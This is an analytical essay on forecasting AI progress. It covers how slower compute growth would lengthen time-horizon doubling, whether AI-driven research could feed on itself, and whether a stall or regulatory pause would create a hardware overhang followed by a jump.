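The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments affects the pace of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as methods improve, and *k* is a constant.

Dividing the second equation by *M* gives the growth rate of methods, k·E^λ / M^β. This rate stays constant only if M^β grows as fast as E^λ. If M^β grows faster than E^λ, the rate falls, and if it grows more slowly, the rate rises. The growth rate of methods therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

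Suppose that training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*. Effective compute then grows at g·(1 + λ/β). If an extra 1% of effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth rate of H = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew exponentially, so both growth rates in this equation were constant. γ was therefore constant too, which makes F a power law. If γ stays the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

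Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fivefold annual growth gives 2.2-fold growth, the square root of five. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on an earlier study of OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute alone makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also rises tenfold, the horizon eventually becomes almost eight times as long, because the extra experiments lead to better methods.

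### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but were trained with much the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. For most of the models, they estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark.

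That shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The horizon levelled off somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of parameters to text varied between models. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949 but did not fully remove the levelling off.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it supports only part of the theory. The test holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether faster growth in experiments causes faster growth in methods. Historically, compute, spending and research staff all grew quickly together, so the trend alone can't separate their effects. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive either.

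The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which compute growth continues until about 2028 and then slows. On the old trend, models would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033, and an 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the higher success rate because models start further from it, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed. Delays are also longer for longer tasks, for the same reason.

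If the levelling-off is real, the delays get longer. Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast with returns that shrink as compute grows, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

Two of the forecast's inputs are out of date. The paper assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent pace at roughly every four months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for the best model measured by early 2026. Reaching one-month tasks, which METR counts as 167 working hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. At four months each, models would get there around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than on the old trend. The spending projections date from September 2025, before Anthropic made its recent commitments to buy computing.

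The proportional rule doesn't depend on those inputs, so it also applies to the newer pace. Going from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks takes 3.4 doublings, or 13 to 14 months at four months per doubling. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the total is about 27 months. If compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects once spending levels off, each doubling takes 15 months and the total is more than four years.

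### How soon a slowdown would show

These figures assume that algorithmic progress adjusts quickly, which Whitfill and colleagues say takes months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses instead that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half, as researchers learned to make better use of what they had. On this view, a slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032.

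The two positions amount to different values of λ. In the second equation, if compute stops growing, the growth rate of methods halves after 1/(λg) years, where *g* is the earlier growth rate of compute. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, *g* is 1.6. If doubling the experiments doubles the pace of discovery, λ is 1 and the halving takes about seven months. For the halving to take two or three years, λ would have to be 0.2 to 0.3, at which doubling the experiments speeds up discovery by about 15 to 24%. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between these values.

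The recent acceleration is a more direct problem for the proportional rule. Under the rule, for the doubling time to fall from seven months to four, compute would have had to grow almost 17-fold a year instead of fivefold. Public figures for compute show no such increase. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found that faster growth in the company's training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, as quoted in the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Compute for experiments may still have grown faster. But if progress can speed up without a matching change in compute, it might also slow down by less than the rule predicts.

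### If researchers matter too

The second equation includes compute but not the number of researchers, so adding researchers, human or artificial, would achieve nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods without more hardware. They consider the assumption plausible, but chose it partly because it simplifies the mathematics.

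The paper's appendix models progress as depending on both experiments and staff. It uses estimates for OpenAI in which staff have about two-thirds of the weight in research and their numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still affects the horizon directly, and because staff growth adds little compared with compute growing several-fold a year.

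If compute stopped growing altogether, the growing workforce would still lengthen the horizon, but by the same formula it would do so at about an eighth of the former rate, so a four-month doubling time would become about 32 months. The human workforce can't keep growing 1.6-fold a year for long. But AI systems that do the work of researchers could multiply much faster, which would make the doubling time under the formula much shorter.

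### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when this feedback would be strong enough to accelerate progress without any growth in compute or human staff. In the loop they describe, better methods make a model more capable, which raises research output, which improves methods again. Progress accelerates by itself if each improvement leads to a larger one.

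Making AI methods 1% more efficient is estimated to raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 0.065 points. In recent years, the efficiency of methods and the research effort spent on improving them both grew roughly threefold a year, so 1% more research effort eventually makes methods about 1% more efficient. The loop from better methods to better models to more research effort therefore sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 ECI points raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

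The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little or nothing to speed up software engineering. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, or about 60% of the threshold.

Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Different assumptions about productivity could explain much of the gap between these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and they cite METR's survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, each ECI point adds only 2 to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to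 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 60% of the required strength, a 1% gain in methods leads to a further gain of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. But the first 1% has to come from outside the loop, such as from more compute or more people, so the loop doesn't prevent a slowdown in compute from slowing progress. If the growth of every outside input halved, the rate of progress would eventually halve too, though it would start from a higher rate than without the loop.

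The loop may also be getting stronger. AI coding tools helped researchers far more in 2026 than in 2024, so an average over the whole period understates the current effect. Cunningham and colleagues say their calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them add that several bottlenecks could cause an acceleration to die out, but the evidence for any one of them is not overwhelming.

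### Whether experiments would hold it back

Experiments are the most important bottleneck for the fifth premise. If AI systems produced ideas a hundred times faster but had no more chips to test them on, most ideas would go untested. However, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same hardware. Progress might then keep accelerating even if the number of chips never grew.

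The equation for methods shows when that would happen. If better methods increase effective experimental compute in proportion to M, *E* becomes M·E, and the growth rate of methods becomes k·E^λ·M^(λ−β). With *E* fixed, this rises over time only if λ is greater than β. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call the ratio corresponding to λ/β the returns to research and development. If it is above 1, doubling the research input more than doubles the efficiency of the software. The estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI is just below 1, but a single company's estimate that close to 1 can't settle whether the ratio is above or below it.

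Some improvements also help only in larger training runs, as the comparison between LSTMs and transformers suggested. In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better methods add nothing once they get ahead of the available compute. If compute stopped growing, capability would then eventually stop rising too, no matter how many researchers AI could replace.

AI systems might also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. METR found a similar pattern when it had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose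 labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The test covers one small, heavily optimised program, and newer agents might get further.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has published the most data on how much AI contributes to its research. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from about 1% early in the year. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

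AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, or smaller, if the 26% is mostly work that wasn't delaying anything else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also compares AI and human choices about how to proceed with research. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Better choices are valuable, but this comparison doesn't show how much sooner a project finishes.

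The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over a working year, which is less than half the pay of a junior researcher there. OpenAI evidently thinks the tools are worth the money, but the spending figures don't measure how much they add to research output.

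METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled comes closest to measuring the result. Noahpinion also quotes METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If both estimates are right, AI raised the pace of progress by roughly 80%. METR used Anthropic's private capability index instead of the public ECI, so outsiders can't check the calculation. A doubling also doesn't show that the feedback loop has crossed the threshold, since feedback at 60% of the threshold strength can more than double the effect of other inputs.

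Two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, read the public record differently. In work summarised by Noahpinion, they agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite, because he thinks AI research rewards the same persistence that recently made AI so good at mathematics. But a mathematical idea can often be checked at little cost, while an idea for training larger models may need an expensive experiment.

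### Four cases

The table applies these arguments to the step from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks. The range for halved growth runs from the version with staff to the version without. The third case assumes that the research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. With a fixed staff, each doubling would take longer than the last. The fourth case assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

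| Case | Doubling time | Time from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 4 months | 13–14 months |
| Compute growth halves | 7–8 months | 24–27 months |
| Compute growth stops | about 32 months | about 9 years |
| AI research feeds on itself | 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.2 | about 12 months |

Over a step this short, the first and last cases differ by less than two months, which is too little to detect in METR's measurements, but the gap grows later. If the doubling time kept shrinking by 10% with each doubling, all the remaining doublings would take only 40 months in total. Some limit would presumably stop this sooner, but a forecaster who waited for clear evidence of acceleration would have little time left to act on it.

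### What forecasters expect

In February 2026, Toby Ord forecast that scaling would contribute about half as much as before, which is closest to the second case. He based this on the rising cost of reinforcement learning, so he could be right even if compute growth did not halve. Nesov's slowdown would begin after 2028 and be more severe, somewhere between the second and third cases.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, expects AI progress to continue at the current pace or faster. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that she thought it reasonable to expect AI systems to handle 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Reaching that from 12 hours in February would require task length to double about every three months. Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

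The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, leans towards the fourth case. It brought its forecasts forward after METR's report on Anthropic, as did several other forecasters. Mowshowitz disagrees with the group in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superintelligence in 2027 that can fully automate AI research at under 50%, though "not so far under". He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, but warns that some people are overreacting to METR's report and treating a possibility as the baseline.

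Larger groups have been more cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Those answers predate most of the evidence from 2026. In a more recent paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft, and others describe an intelligence explosion as possible but uncertain. According to InfoCom, they write that limited hardware, the difficulty of fully automating research, or diminishing returns could stop it.

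The forecasts of a slowdown and of an acceleration are partly about different years. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project write about 2027, while Nesov expects money to keep compute growing until about 2028. If AI can take over most research before then, the loop might become strong enough to continue when compute slows. Otherwise, compute growth would slow while AI research still depended on it.

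## Whether a stall would end in a jump

If the money for larger training runs ran out before AI systems could do most AI research, progress would slow. The slowdown might end abruptly, because anyone who found a better method could run it on all the hardware that had accumulated in the meantime. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010, when Shulman was at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, and Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford.

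### Why a late breakthrough might be sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast by several AI researchers. They expected computers more powerful than the human brain to be cheap within a few decades, and thought somebody would probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. By this reasoning, human-level AI should exist before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's blog post about his and Shulman's conference talk, adds a further step, in which human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, with AI systems rapidly building better ones.

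Sandberg considers the premise about hardware pretty plausible and the premise about an explosion moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attack the premise in between, that good hardware will lead to the software for AI, because people can have the hardware without knowing how to write the software. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Sandberg suggests that AI depends on rare inventions that must come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

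If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears as soon as a rich project can afford to run it. It takes up nearly all the project's computers, so few copies can run, and growth after that is only as fast as the growth of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving long after it is good enough to run human-level AI. Suppose each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year. A budget that would have paid for one copy when the hardware was first good enough would pay for about five if the software arrived five years late, and about 840 if it arrived 20 years late. Spare hardware could also run one AI much faster than a human thinks (Salamon 2011).

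Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

### Whether a late transition could be smooth

Neural networks don't fit either branch well. Compute has driven much of their progress, which suggests a hardware bottleneck, but the chips that train a model can then run many copies of it. A reader of AI Impacts' work on overhang guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on eight. If so, the training chips could have run about 1,250 copies. Even an early, hardware-limited breakthrough could therefore be more abrupt than Sandberg expected.

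A late, smooth transition is also easier to defend than he suggests. Human-level AI might need far more compute than people assumed in 2010, and compute might grow slowly. In Nesov's forecast, the next 2,000-fold increase after 2028 takes 22 years. If human-level AI needed about that much compute, it would arrive near the end of those years, with little hardware to spare.

The transition could also be smooth if software were the bottleneck but improved in many small steps, as it did in chess. Chess ratings rose steadily despite the ten-year overhang because each improvement was useful immediately. A jump requires both abundant hardware and software that does little until somebody finds the last missing piece.

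Even then, the change would take time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. The need to run experiments might also slow AI systems that tried to improve their own methods. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which a more negative value of ρ means that research effort is a worse substitute for compute. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold with the same number of chips.

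At 30 times the normal pace, a year's progress would take 12 days, so the change would not be smooth. If effort and compute have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up is 2 to the power 1/|ρ|, so a ρ of −0.5 would limit it to fourfold. Fixed hardware can therefore prevent a jump or only limit its size, depending on the value of ρ, which nobody has measured well.

### What happens to the chips

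Shulman and Sandberg's argument for a sharp late transition assumes that hardware keeps improving while AI progress stalls. That assumption was reasonable in 2010, when AI accounted for little of the demand for chips. By 2026, one analyst expected AI to use most of the world's standard working memory. If AI companies stopped buying chips, chipmakers would lose much of the money that pays for new factories and designs.

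Existing chips would also wear out, but not immediately, because most would still be new when the boom ended. At 2.6-fold growth a year, Epoch AI's estimate for raw compute in the year to November 2026, about 62% of capacity is less than a year old. The table assumes that every chip lasts five years and sets the stock at the start of the stall to 1. With level spending, buyers spend as much each year as in the last year of the boom, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before.

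| Years into the stall | Buying stops | Spending stays level | Boom continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 6.8 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.5 | 119 |

A stall caused by lost funding therefore builds no new overhang, but leaves the existing one nearly intact for about three years. Someone who found a better method two years after a crash could still use 95% of the hardware, but after six years they would have to wait for new chips. In practice the stock would decline more gradually, because some chips fail early and others stay in use longer, such as the six-year-old A100s that customers were still renting in 2026. Suppliers would also deliver some hardware after the crash under contracts developers had already signed.

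A crash would make this hardware cheap. A company can cut its research budget within months, but the owner of a data centre needs years of rent to recover the cost of building it. Once that money is spent, an owner with no better offer gains by accepting any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep. The remaining researchers could then afford experiments they couldn't have afforded in the boom. If investors had lost faith in larger models, those researchers would also have more reason to try other designs. But there would be fewer of them, since many would have left for other work.

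The commoditisation argument, however, usually involves a shift of money from training to applications (premise 4), not a crash. Applications need chips too. If cheap models led hospitals, banks and software companies to use far more AI, operators would keep buying hardware even if frontier models stopped improving. This is the case in the middle column, or even the right-hand one. A stall in which applications thrive would therefore produce a much larger overhang than one in which the whole industry runs out of money.

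Most of those chips would be busy serving customers, but a better method could free them without reducing income. If the method did the same work with a tenth of the compute, an operator could serve every existing customer with a tenth of its chips and use the rest for the new system. The operator could do this at once if the method worked with existing models, or after a few months if it had to train a new model first. Lower prices might then attract enough new customers to fill the spare chips, so the operator would have to choose between selling more answers and training a better model.

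### A stall imposed by rule

Governments could also stop progress deliberately, by limiting how much compute a developer may use for training. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which again uses "overhang" in its training sense, Stein-Perlman argues that such a pause leads to a jump only if either the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and progress then largely catches up with where it would have been.

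A restriction could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down or a government feared a rival was ahead. If it stays in force and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter. Stein-Perlman therefore advises anyone who proposes a limit to plan for its end, perhaps by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs.

It is harder to say whether progress would catch up. Suppose training compute would have grown fivefold a year, but a pause holds it fixed for two years. Catching up would then require a 25-fold jump. If growth only resumes at the old rate, developers stay two years behind permanently. The fivefold growth is the product of about 1.4-fold from better chips and 3.57-fold from higher spending, so a developer that restarts with its old budget and newer chips would fall between these two cases.

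| Training compute relative to the start of the pause | Year 2, when the pause ends | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full catch-up | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Old budget, newer chips | 2 | 10 | 49 |
| Growth resumes from the old level | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Better chips alone provide only a twofold jump. For the rest, developers would need about 13 times as much money, and someone would already need to have built the chips.

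A 25-fold jump in training compute also wouldn't make up for two lost years of progress. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, it would make the time horizon about 4 times as long. Two uninterrupted years would have made it about 17 times as long, because experiments would also have produced better methods.

Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of its size in 2018. The estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier suggest that methods improved 2.8-fold a year, or about 60-fold over the next four years. A training run with GPT-4's compute in 2018 would therefore have had roughly the same effect as a run with GPT-3's compute in 2022.

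Stein-Perlman also expects experience to help, so that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better AI systems also bring in revenue, investment, talent and data, and they help with research, so a pause would weaken several inputs to progress. He concludes that progress after a pause would fall somewhere between catching up fully and resuming at the old rate, but he doesn't know where.

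A model by the economist Li Gan gives results that fall in between. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. After a two-year pause at the start of this period, a developer would have 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. Solving Gan's equation for this case gives 6.5 months for the remaining progress instead of 18. The developer would finish 12.5 months late, having made up nearly half the lost time.

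These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and assumed the relation between compute and research speed. The model also assumes that hardware keeps growing during the pause, which is the point in dispute. But Gan shows that an overhang need not cause a jump. A developer that restarts after a year could repeat the original path at its original speed with an eighth of its compute, instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. A regulator could require this if it could check how developers used their chips.

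Growing compute also makes a pause easier to evade. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that pause while one is six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader paused. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less than half the time to detect the breach and respond.

### Whether overhang is a reason against a pause

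*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues against a pause because hardware would keep improving during it. Most proposals at the time would have stopped larger training runs but not hardware research. The price-performance of graphics chips had doubled every 2.5 years, and at that rate AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of that improvement immediately, and safety researchers would have little time to study each new system and correct its faults before the next arrived. Lifting the pause slowly would not fully solve this, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

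*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause mainly delays dangerous systems and that any jump afterwards is a side effect. It says that people who think the jump would outweigh the delay should have to show it. A pause would mean fewer large training runs, so chipmakers would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and developers would improve their tools more slowly. Much of the work would also have to be done in sequence, so it might take nearly as long after the pause as before it.

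One reader who replied to *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected a much larger jump, of roughly 32,000-fold over a three-year pause. The reader got this by multiplying gains of 64-fold from hardware, 64-fold from methods and 8-fold from higher spending. The historical rates used earlier give 2.7-fold for hardware and 22-fold for methods. With the reader's figure for spending, the total is about 480-fold, compared with 2,700-fold for three years without a pause. That would still be a very large jump, but most of it comes from methods and spending, and a pause could slow both.

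Much of the discussion was about demand. Some argued that people would keep using existing models, so chipmakers would keep investing, and that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs while other research continued. The post's author replied that manufacturers had expanded so cautiously even during a boom that chips ran short, and that they would be even more cautious if their largest customers stopped ordering. The reader who had predicted the 32,000-fold jump answered that the shortage could just as well have come from physical limits on how fast anyone can build.

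Recent spending figures suggest that whether a pause would end in a jump depends on what it covers. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a cap on those runs alone would leave most demand for chips intact. But serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, so a ban on all research into more capable models would remove a large part of demand, and hardware would probably grow much more slowly. *An illustrative model of backfire risks* makes a related point about narrow pauses. In its model of a research pause, investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency each have their own overhang, and reducing one increases the others.

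A pause can be worthwhile even if a jump follows. In the example from Gan's equations, safety researchers gain 24 months with the paused systems but lose 11.5 months with the stronger ones that follow. This trade is a net loss only if a month with the stronger systems is worth more than about twice as much as a month with the paused ones. Opponents of a pause often believe the stronger systems are worth far more than that, because theories about systems that don't exist yet have a poor record. Better estimates of the overhang wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how safety research works.

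Some people have used the fear of overhang to argue for speeding up. They reason that if the smartest AI always needed most of the world's computers, no breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which opposes the race to superhuman AI, objects that an AI running on that much hardware might discover much more efficient methods. It adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. New hardware adds to the overhang unless developers are already using all of it for their best systems.

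### Overhang in other technologies

In 2023 a researcher at AI Impacts looked for technologies that had stalled for outside reasons while their main input kept improving, then caught up quickly. He searched several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies and a database of 135 cost and production records, for a clear trend followed by a pause and a burst of growth back to the trend. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. He found no good example.

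The land speed record came closest to a jump after a stall. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and drivers who put them in cars broke the record repeatedly within two years. The new records didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people had put much money into the record, so people working on a more valuable technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner.

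Prohibition is a possible test of whether progress jumps after a ban ends, because the United States outlawed alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. The researcher found no comparable figures for production costs before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that costs fell suddenly.

A reader discussing the search suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as an example of an overhang. The treaties limited battleships, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States quickly built carriers during the Second World War. The researcher checked records of total tonnage and saw a possible overhang for the American navy, perhaps one for the Italian navy, and none for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, with some errors as large as tenfold. The United States would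 also have built many ships during the war even without the treaties.

The researcher suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere, and makers of the main input lose a customer. Another reader objected that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend on compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. The distinction is fair, but cheaper chips alone provide only the twofold step calculated above, and a pause could easily interrupt the spending behind the rest of the increase in compute.

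The most relevant cases for a stall caused by commoditisation are ones the search excluded. Optical cables stopped improving for a time because engineers had exhausted one design, and the next needed three changes to work together. Once engineers had made all three, performance rose quickly and returned to its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also had slow periods as old designs reached their limits, then improved rapidly with new ones. These pauses had technical causes, so they are weak evidence about what happens after a government lifts a ban, but diminishing returns to larger models would be a pause of the same kind. The two cases show that a stalled technology can catch up after a new design, though neither shows that a stockpile of hardware caused the rapid improvement.

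Pauses in AI training have been too short to provide better evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. A second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that training restarted on 1 October. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises by about 6% in two weeks, and nobody could tell from benchmark scores whether OpenAI had made up a gap that small.
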